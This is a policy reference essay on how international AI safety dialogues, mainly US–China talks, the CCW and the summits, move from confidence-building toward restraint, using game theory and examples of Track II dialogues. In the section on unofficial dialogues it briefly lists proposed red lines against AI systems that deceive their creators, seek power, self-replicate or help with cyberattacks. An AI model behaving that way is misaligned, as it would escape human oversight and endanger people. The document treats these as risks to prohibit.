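# How international AI safety dialogues move from confidence-building to preventive measures

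## Confidence-building, prevention and the AI talks now under way

International dialogues on AI safety are talks in which governments, or experts close to them, discuss dangers of artificial intelligence such as accidents, cyberattacks, weapons that choose their own targets, and systems that people can no longer control. Most begin by exchanging information, and many organizers hope they will end in commitments that prevent harm. In November 2026, two of these talks stopped short of such commitments within days of each other. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave themselves two more years to develop an accord on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In Shenzhen, Presidents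 Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This report comes from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

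Whether results like these count as progress depends on what "confidence-building" and "prevention" mean, and diplomats use both words loosely.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure aims to reduce mistrust and misreading without limiting what either side may build or do. Examples include sharing information and opening a contact line. The term entered diplomatic language when 35 states from both sides of the Cold War adopted the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. A large military exercise looks to a neighbouring country much like preparation for an invasion. A government that cannot tell the two apart may mobilise in response, and its neighbour may then read that as a threat.

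The Final Act's remedy was modest and rested "upon a voluntary basis". The signatories undertook to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The notice had to give the purpose of the exercise, the states taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant. Governments could choose to announce smaller exercises and to invite foreign observers, and the host decided how many observers came and on what terms.

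These provisions did not cap the size of an exercise. A state could put half a million soldiers in the field if it notified its neighbours three weeks in advance. The neighbours could then compare the announcement with what happened. If exercises went ahead as announced year after year, the announcements became believable, and a large unannounced movement became a warning sign.

Later definitions describe the purpose of confidence-building measures more than their content. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines them as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. According to Global Partners Digital (2019), guidelines that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1988 say states should use them to remove the causes of misunderstanding, misinterpretation and miscalculation. Definitions by purpose cover a wide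 range of measures, and UNODA's own catalogue runs from hotlines and the exchange of military budgets to bans on live-fire drills, limits on the number of weapons in use and demilitarised zones. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2024) divides the measures into actions to take (transparency and cooperation) and actions to avoid, which she calls constraint measures. She finds that states have promoted constraint measures less often in worldwide forums than in bilateral or regional ones.

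The UN's broad usage makes it hard to test whether confidence-building leads to prevention. If a ban on live-fire drills counts as confidence-building, the answer is yes by definition, and no record of actual talks could show otherwise. The narrower sense used here excludes constraints, which leaves the question open.

The choice of words is also political, because "confidence-building" can describe either a first step or a final goal. In the CCW talks, governments that disagree about almost everything else have supported confidence-building measures. Puscas reports that several states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons insist that such measures must not become a substitute for one, while others regard them as an important goal in themselves.

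### Preventive measures, preventive diplomacy and arms control

A preventive measure is a commitment to do something, or to refrain from it, before harm occurs, and it narrows what a party is free to do. Puscas's example of a constraint is a later European agreement, the Vienna Document of 1999, which limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three calendar years. A state might have to cancel a large exercise to comply, whereas the Helsinki rule required only that it give notice.

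This distinction does not depend on legal force. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange declarations about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Although the treaty is binding, these declarations are confidence-building measures because they share information. A political promise with no legal force can be a preventive measure if it rules something out.

Preventive diplomacy deals with disputes between states, whereas a preventive measure doesn't require a dispute. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, described preventive diplomacy in 1992 as action to prevent disputes between parties, to keep existing disputes from escalating into conflicts and to limit the spread of those conflicts. The ANU National Security College's *Preventing conflict in our region*, which quotes him, lists its usual tools as mediation, special envoys, fact-finding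 missions and early warning. An envoy who calms a border dispute has practised preventive diplomacy even if neither side has given anything up. Two friendly governments with no dispute between them would still be adopting a preventive measure if they agreed to hold back dangerous AI models until testers had examined them.

Confidence-building and prevention are easy to confuse in Asia, where the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum built around the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, has made preventive diplomacy the second of its three stages. According to ASEAN's *Preventive Diplomacy*, the forum agreed in 2001 that preventive diplomacy requires the consent of all directly involved parties and creates no legal obligation. The forum also counts trust-building and better communication channels among the possible measures. A forum can therefore enter its "preventive" stage without any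 member accepting a limit on its conduct.

Arms control, meaning agreed limits on the kinds, numbers, placement or use of weapons, is the concept closest to preventive measures. Every such limit is a preventive measure, but preventive measures on AI can also cover things other than weapons, such as the training or release of a civilian model. Arms control agreements also tend to come with data exchanges and notification duties, which by themselves are confidence-building measures. Under the 1988 UN guidelines, confidence-building measures are neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it.

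### Five levels of commitment

The five-level scale below describes the steps between a first telephone call and an inspected ban. The scale is original to this reference, and diplomats do not use it. Each level comes with an example about two neighbours who share a wall.

1. Contact: each side can reach the other. The neighbours swap telephone numbers.
2. Information exchange: each side tells the other what it chooses to tell. They chat over the fence about the building work they have in mind.
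3. Duty to notify: each side owes the other word of certain events. Each promises a week's warning before noisy work.
4. Stated restraint: each side declares that it will not do a certain thing. They promise not to drill after ten in the evening.
5. Verified restraint: each side makes such a promise and the other can check it. They fix a noise meter to the shared wall, and both can read it.

Contact, information exchange and the duty to notify are confidence-building measures. Stated and verified restraint are preventive measures.

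The scale ranks commitments by how much freedom a party gives up, not by how much good they do. A promise never to do something that nobody wanted to do is at the fourth level, but it may be less useful than a working telephone line, which is at the first. The levels also don't predict the order in which commitments are made. Two presidents can announce a restraint before their officials have exchanged any information, and the same two governments can be at the fourth level on nuclear weapons and at the first on cyberattacks. UNODA similarly says that the number of confidence-building measures a state takes part in does not correlate with how secure or stable it is.

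### Three hard cases

A hotline is the hardest measure to classify as confidence-building or prevention, because its whole purpose is to prevent harm but it doesn't restrict what either side may do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set up one, a telegraph circuit backed by a radio link, so that their leaders could communicate directly in a military crisis. They used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Each government kept every option it had before, including leaving a message unanswered. The scale ranks measures by what the parties have agreed to give up, not by their value, so a hotline belongs at the level of contact. It ranks below even an empty promise, although it may have helped avert a nuclear war.

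Advance notice of a missile launch is closer to the line between confidence-building and prevention. UNODA lists notice of missile tests among communication measures, alongside notice of exercises and troop movements. But a government that owes notice can no longer launch without warning, and Puscas concedes that such a rule contains an implicit restraint. She counts a measure as a constraint only if its text was written as one from the start. That is workable but a little arbitrary, since "give notice before every launch" and "never launch without notice" require the same conduct. It seems better to ask whether any launches remain forbidden once notice has been given. If some do, such as those over a neighbour's territory, the measure is a restraint; otherwise it is a duty to notify, however it is worded. By the same test, a government that must tell another before a company on its soil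 trains a very large AI model has accepted a duty to notify. If it must also stop the training when the model fails a safety test, it has accepted a preventive measure.

The unverified pledge raises the opposite doubt, that something classed as prevention may be only talk. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying that President Biden and President Xi, in Lima in November 2024, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed those words. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that it was the first time China had made such a statement. The pledge is a restraint because it rules out one use of AI, but it gives neither party a way to check that the other is keeping its word, and "affirmed the need" is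 softer than "will not".

The Lima statement counts as stated restraint, in its weakest form. A sceptic can say that such a pledge restrains no one, because no government has an interest in handing its nuclear arsenal to a machine and none could catch the other doing so. But specialists in nuclear, biological, space and cyber security whose experience Puscas collected found that voluntary commitments create an expectation of compliance, and that states that abandon them abruptly have met with stern political reactions. On that view, a government faces political consequences if others find it breaking even an unchecked pledge.

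The argument depends on publication, though. Other states can hold a government only to a text they can read, and for the Shenzhen understanding they have only one side's oral summary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to settle which operations count as major. Until a text is published, it is safer to call the understanding a reported restraint than a stated one.

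### Official and unofficial dialogue

Only governments can take on these commitments, but people outside government also take part in the talks. Diplomats distinguish three formats. Track I talks are between governments, such as the first formal US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Track II talks are between private experts, such as academics, retired officials and engineers from AI companies. In Track 1.5 talks, these experts meet with serving officials, who attend in a private capacity and can listen, test ideas and speak without binding their ministries. The ANU National Security College recommends this mixed format for discussing the consequences of a major conflict in the Indo-Pacific, which it says allows frank and independent assessments.

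When relations are bad, unofficial talks can continue even if official ones stall. Asia Financial reported that in the year before the Lima meeting, official US–China talks on nuclear arms briefly resumed and then stalled, while semi-official exchanges between Chinese academics and American scholars and retired officials continued. Experts in such talks can exchange information and draft joint statements, but a restraint or a duty to notify binds a government only when that government adopts it.

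### The main AI dialogues

The table covers talks between governments. It includes the US–China channel, the CCW, the ASEAN Regional Forum, the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Consensus means that any participant can block a text by objecting. The last column gives the highest level that governments had reached on AI by early December 2026. For the ASEAN Regional Forum, it gives the level reached on security in general, because AI is not among the eight areas of cooperation that ASEAN lists for the forum.

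| Dialogue | Members | Decision rule | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Stated restraint (nuclear use, 2024) |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | Information exchange |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Open discussion, no binding decisions | Information exchange |
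| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties | Consensus | Information exchange |
| ASEAN Regional Forum | 27 participants | Consultation and consensus | Information exchange (not specific to AI) |

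## The argument that trust must come before restraint

The usual case for starting with confidence-building measures is that rival governments will not limit what they do with AI until they trust each other more. The argument has four premises:

1. Mistrust is what keeps states from restraint.
2. Exchanging information reduces mistrust.
3. States that mistrust each other less will accept restraint.
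4. This happens fast enough to matter.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a detailed version of this argument in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The paper proposes a way to run the government dialogue on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to open two months earlier, in May 2026. Technical specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers from AI models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they would not bargain. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow "eventually", but only after gradual confidence-building had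 restored a minimum of trust. A wider agenda would bring in disputes over chip exports and open-source models, and the first official meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had already veered into politics and trade.

Others describe a similar sequence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which players act out a race between companies and states. It finds that a good outcome is most likely when early recognition of the problem is followed by years of trust-building and eventually by treaties with rigorous verification. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that progress in official talks probably depends on a minimum of mutual confidence. Xiao would begin with emergency contact points between agencies, which could grow into a crisis channel.

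The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that both governments would be worse off in an all-out race than under mutual restraint, but each fears that the other would keep racing in secret. Regular exchange lets each side see how the other handles the danger, including what it tests for and whether it shares bad news. Officials who have found the other side accurate on small matters can risk relying on it in larger ones. Once they are confident enough, restraint serves each side's own interest and doesn't require goodwill. Because exchange requires little of either side, it can begin while relations are bad.

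MacCarthy and Schonander treat trust as a condition for red lines but do not claim that it will produce them. They prefer "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safety measure for its own reasons, and advise the two governments against aiming for a binding treaty or shared norms.

### The assurance game

Game theorists call the situation an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The term "stag hunt" comes from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis applied to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but one who doubts the others will stay is better off chasing a rabbit.

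Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will show restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so A races. If B reasons the same way, both get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both showed restraint.

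The numbers are invented, but their order matches Jervis's stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at the same order for a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). But *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt and similar games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation. For instance, governments choose many times and can restrain themselves a little or a lot. The example shows what the argument depends on, but it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

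### Mistrust or interest?

States that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into a race. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that strong threatened any country with a coast or overseas trade. This problem, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, is called the security dilemma.

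In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organizations access to strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander note that no Chinese institution was among them, and that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request. The Chinese government may see a programme that protects American networks as a way to collect means of breaking into Chinese ones.

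A critic can answer that the real obstacle is self-interest. If the winner expects lasting dominance, the payoff for racing alone might rise from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p and restraint is worth 4p, so restraint is better only if p is above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is played only once, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

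Two recent models suggest that mistrust is the obstacle only under some conditions. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how certain the states are about what it takes to build such a system. Both states pause without needing any trust if they fear catastrophe enough, but they race if they fear losing more, especially when they are nearly level. Under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Only one of the model's four "worlds" has both states preferring a mutual pause but hesitating for fear that the other will cheat, and that is where confidence-building could make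 the difference.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar division in a different way. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but each finds it worthwhile to keep pace with safety knowledge when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

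There are three replies to the objection from interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives one for the most extreme case, a race to superintelligence. A state has reason to join that race only if it expects a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of such an advantage might drive a nuclear-armed rival to attack first, and a system that powerful would be harder to control and more dangerous if control failed. If both governments see this, they are in an assurance game after all. The paper's illustrative payoffs to each state are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice whenever p is above 1/9.

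Jervis points to repetition. Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5, but the game goes on indefinitely, and each state restrains itself until the other cheats, then races in every later round. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that, instead of 4 every time. Restraint is then the better choice for any state that values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. This doesn't apply to a government that expects a single round to settle the contest, because it has no future cooperation to protect.

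Governments may also change their minds about the danger. Suppose they value winning at 5 but believe any race carries some chance of ruin, worth 0. If they put that chance above 20%, racing alone is worth less than 4. At 40%, racing alone is worth 3 again, a mutual race is worth 1.2, and restraint is the better choice when p is above about 0.55.

Scientists who compare test results could therefore bring about restraint even if neither government trusted the other more than before. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Singer concludes that concern about such risks is no longer one-sided. Restraint achieved this way would count in favour of dialogue but against the first premise, because the governments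 would have changed their view of their own interests.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

But suppose mistrust is the obstacle and p is 0.5. For simplicity, call a state trustworthy if it will restrain itself and untrustworthy if it will race. Whether an exchange can raise p above 2/3 depends on how an untrustworthy state would behave in it.

Imagine 100 states, of which 50 are trustworthy and 50 are not, and a costly step such as letting foreign experts test an unreleased model. If 90% of the trustworthy states and 30% of the untrustworthy ones take the step, 45 of the 60 states that take it are trustworthy. Taking the step therefore raises p, the probability that a state is trustworthy, from 0.5 to 0.75, which is high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Only 5 of the 40 states that refuse are trustworthy, so refusing lowers p to 0.125. If all 100 states gave a friendly speech instead,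 half of the speakers would be trustworthy, so this cheap talk would leave p at 0.5.

One costly signal may not be enough. From p = 0.3, the same step raises p only to 0.56, and reaching 0.79 takes a second, independent step. Both states also have to send signals, because a well-meaning state that still fears its rival will race.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with signals of this kind if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. They should be more willing because an untrustworthy state that cooperates gives up a chance to exploit the other side, whereas a trustworthy state gives up nothing it wanted. Some step should therefore be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state without deterring a trustworthy one. The paper applies this idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts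 to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending up front, as when they mobilize troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. A government could sink costs in AI safety by building a testing centre for foreign scientists, or tie its hands by promising voters that no company will release a powerful model untested. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* later described two more kinds of cost and found in experiments that all four make a signal more credible when the cost is high.

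This is a problem for the second premise, because governments give up little by exchanging most kinds of information. A government that planned to race would willingly present its testing methods. The Brookings plan deliberately requires no reciprocal concessions, which makes the dialogue easier to start but also less revealing.

Two points support this argument. First, information that the other side can check is somewhat more credible, because a liar risks exposure. The Helsinki notices of military exercises worked this way. Second, even talk that carries no direct penalty for lying sometimes helps. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that would almost certainly prefer that neither acquired new weapons, but that would each arm if they expected the other to. A tiny chance that one of them is bent on arming can make a race certain, because each expects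 the other to arm out of fear. If the two can talk first, and states bent on arming are rare enough, the paper shows that the chance of a race can fall close to zero. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) likewise found that such talk between adversaries can change how states see each other's intentions. The condition that states bent on arming be rare is demanding for Washington and Beijing, since each suspects the other of being such a state.

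Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and made each one either "benign", earning most when both cooperated, or "hostile", earning most by cheating a cooperator. Players knew their own type but knew only the odds that their partner was benign or hostile. Each pair played two rounds, so that a player's choice in the first could signal their type before the second. Yoder and Haynes varied how much money was at stake in the first round.

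When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice the second, they sent nearly 85%, but many benign players were afraid to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best when the stakes were between these levels, as the theory predicts. But when players began with only a one-in-three chance that the other was benign, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that low initial trust need not prevent reassurance as long as the first stakes are right. Students playing for a dollar or so are a poor stand-in for governments, but the researchers had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation.

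Exchange can also make mistrust worse. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work may advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival more than oneself or expose secrets. For example, researchers who want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country may need detailed knowledge of its networks. For this reason, Singer would keep some subjects out of the talks, including specialist biological knowledge and testers' methods for making models disclose sensitive data.

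Models differ on whether it helps to know a rival's progress. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work in which states that know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress is the danger, because a firm that can conceal its work until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both findings may be right, because the effect depends on the kind of information. A state that learns a rival is close behind is tempted to rush, but early warning that a rival has broken its word makes cheating less attractive.

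### Talks as a substitute for action

The third premise is that states go on to accept limits once they mistrust each other less. In the worked example, p could rise from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing behaviour, because the threshold is 2/3. An observer would see years of improving relations and no restraint, and could not tell whether the process was nearly complete or would never lead to restraint. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government may hesitate to disarm even if it trusts its rival today.

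A harsher view is that talks replace action or serve as cover for delay. Leaders can take credit for a meeting without giving anything up. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The request is reasonable if the aim is to protect the talks, but a government could also use it to hold off sanctions by always scheduling another round. Kydd's theory gives the suspicion some support. Yoder and Haynes explain that when the early stakes are low, hostile states also cooperate, to win trust that they can exploit later, so a state playing for time would be expected to behave well in a low-stakes dialogue.

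But talks cause delay only if something better would have happened without them. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the dialogue, so that Washington could tighten them while the talks went on. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, agrees that tighter controls need not rule out cooperation on safety. Keeping the two separate makes the talks less useful as cover, but it also removes much of what the two sides could trade for restraint. The third premise then depends on each government wanting the limits for its own reasons.

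### Whether trust can keep up with AI

If trust takes years to build, AI may change too much in the meantime. MacCarthy and Schonander's own account of 2026 shows how quickly events can move. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and said it would not release the model publicly. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use until the government lifted the order on that model. All of this took less than ten weeks, and a dialogue that met twice a year could have missed it entirely. Official talks have been even less frequent. Xiao points out that the two governments let more than two years pass after their meeting in May 2024.

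Trust need not grow at a steady rate, however. In the worked example, a single step that required a sacrifice was enough to cross the threshold. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side might also promise to contact the other between meetings when something urgent happens. Exchange may also give the parties more time, because faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Joint safety research could therefore help even before it produced any trust. The fourth premise is still the weakest for the gradual version of the argument, because the simulation games suggest that trust takes years to build and nobody has shown that technical meetings can build it faster.

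### Rules before trust

In the rival approach, states adopt a binding rule first and come to trust each other by keeping it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the main purpose of verification could be to establish initial trust, which would then reinforce itself as states complied with the treaty. The checks would not have to be perfect, because restraint is worthwhile well before either side is certain it can trust the other.

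Checks can also lower how much trust a state needs at the start. If they reveal cheating early enough for the victim to resume racing, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, which would lower the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. If it is worth 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does.

Some people want the US–China dialogue to aim for rules now. McGuire says its goals should include agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the next phase of talks cannot deliver either proposal. Starting with a treaty is difficult because governments that mistrust each other may refuse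 the inspections that would make it credible. Without inspections, signing would not show that a state intends to comply, since a state that meant to cheat would sign too.

MacCarthy and Schonander believe that each government would have kept humans in control of nuclear weapons even without the 2024 pledge to do so. If they are right, restraint served each government's interests whatever the other did, so the pledge is not evidence that rules can come before trust or that trust must come first.

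Kydd's theory doesn't fully support either side, because the first step that builds trust is itself a small act of cooperation with something at stake. For AI, this suggests that governments should start with a limited commitment that a dishonest government would be reluctant to keep, such as a duty to report certain accidents promptly, and move to larger ones if both sides comply. Small restraints may be among the best ways to create trust, so the claim that trust must come before restraint is too simple.

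### What would count as evidence

When restraint follows talks, the talks may not have caused it, since governments that already intend to hold back are also more willing to meet. A better test is whether a government that had rejected a limit accepted it after learning something through an exchange. The table lists what would support or undermine each premise.

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
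|---|---|---|
| Mistrust blocks restraint | A government refuses a limit for fear of cheating, then accepts it once it has reason to expect compliance | A government refuses a limit even though it expects the other side to comply |
| Exchange reduces mistrust | Officials lower their estimate of the threat, or relax precautions, after learning something in talks | Years of exchange leave those estimates unchanged, or one side uses the talks to gather secrets |
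| Less mistrust leads to restraint | Relations improve, and both sides then give up something that they had been doing or planning | Relations improve and meetings continue, but neither side accepts a new limit |
| It happens fast enough | A limit takes effect before the systems that it covers are in wide use | Companies or armed forces deploy the systems while diplomats are still building trust |

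## Expert dialogues, safety institutes and the AI summits

Most exchanges that could build trust over AI take place outside formal negotiations, among scientists, think tanks, government testing institutes and summit attendees. These groups share definitions, risk assessments, methods for testing models and sometimes lessons from simulated crises. Each of these could help governments reach a commitment in a different way.

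### What the participants exchange

Governments need a shared vocabulary before they can agree to limit a danger. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese and American experts noted in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) that this does not match American usage, in which "AI security" mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. If the two countries' presidents promised to keep AI "safe", they might mean different things.

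Risk assessments can change what a government wants, even if it trusts its rival no more than before. The government may be more willing to believe a warning from an international group of scientists than one from its rival, which would gain if the government slowed its AI development.

A limit on what models can do needs a test method that both sides accept. Suppose two governments forbid the release of any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model has a 20% chance of solving each task at each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will find that the model solves about 20% of them, and will approve it. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts will find that it solves about 89%, and will block it. Both have tested honestly, but each government may suspect the other of cheating. The governments would have to agree on the number of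 attempts, the tools and the scoring before they could apply the same limit.

In a scenario exercise, participants act out a crisis to see where it goes wrong. One team might learn that a port has shut down and that the fault came from the other country's network, but not that a malfunctioning AI system caused it. If the team retaliates, the organizers have found a point where a phone call or a duty to notify would have helped. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts.

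### Early proposals and what became of them

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence scholars, published an early list of measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that armed forces would rush poorly tested systems into service, and that a rival might read a machine's mistake as an attack. They suggested talks between experts and between armed forces, openness about how militaries test their systems, and visible markings on autonomous vehicles. They also proposed an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near each other, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Two of their ideas were restraints: keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, and keeping nuclear launches under strict human control.

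Two years later, Shoker and others (2023) reported on a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group. The workshop covered the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Companies build these models, so the proposed measures relied on companies as well as governments. The six measures, none of which would limit what anyone may build, were crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documents describing a model's abilities and limits, labels or watermarks on AI-made content, joint testing and tabletop exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

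| Measure | Proposed by | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launches | Horowitz and Scharre | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for it in 2024 |
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems | Horowitz and Scharre | No agreement so far |
| Documents describing a model | Shoker and others | Leading AI companies publish them for major models |
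| Labels on AI-made content | Shoker and others | China and the EU have made some labelling a legal duty |
| Joint testing | Shoker and others | A network of government institutes has run at least three exercises, without China |
| Hotlines and incident sharing | Shoker and others | Governments have discussed them, including at the G7 in 2026 |

Companies and governments have made the most progress on measures they can carry out alone. A company can describe its own model, and a parliament can require labels, without a rival's consent. Measures that need a rival's help have moved more slowly, except for the nuclear pledge, which probably required neither government to change its plans.

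### Unofficial dialogues

Since 2023, senior computer scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants named in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canada-based researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All three have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able to do. According to a summary in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted to prohibit systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

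These red lines would be preventive measures if governments adopted them, because they would rule out whole classes of AI systems. But a ban on systems that can deceive people depends on a reliable test for deception. Six months later, in Venice, the scientists proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the lines. Drug companies must similarly show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. States could enforce common standards on one another, for example by making access to their markets conditional on compliance. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

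The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a longer and less public dialogue. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds since October 2019, about one every six months, and three research reports on terminology. In the same collection, Sun suggests that the two governments could build on the 2024 nuclear pledge by inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and by dividing nuclear operations into steps and agreeing on where AI is unacceptable. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. The pledge covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not whether software may help detect an incoming missile.

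The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a third dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, former officials and experts from industry, universities and think tanks agreed on recommendations to both governments. The most ambitious was that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. If the governments accepted this, they would reach the level of stated restraint. The experts also called for joint work on red lines and for talks about loss of control that would include leading AI companies. They thought making the two countries' testing methods compatible was more realistic than writing uniform standards.

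All three dialogues have reached the level of information exchange, although they have also drafted restraints for governments to adopt.

### Did these dialogues change policy?

The most direct evidence of influence would be an official saying that an unofficial meeting had changed a government's position. Xiao and colleagues argue that the Tsinghua talks reduce misunderstanding, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations calls such talks indispensable. Neither names a decision that the talks changed, so the case for their influence rests mostly on timing.

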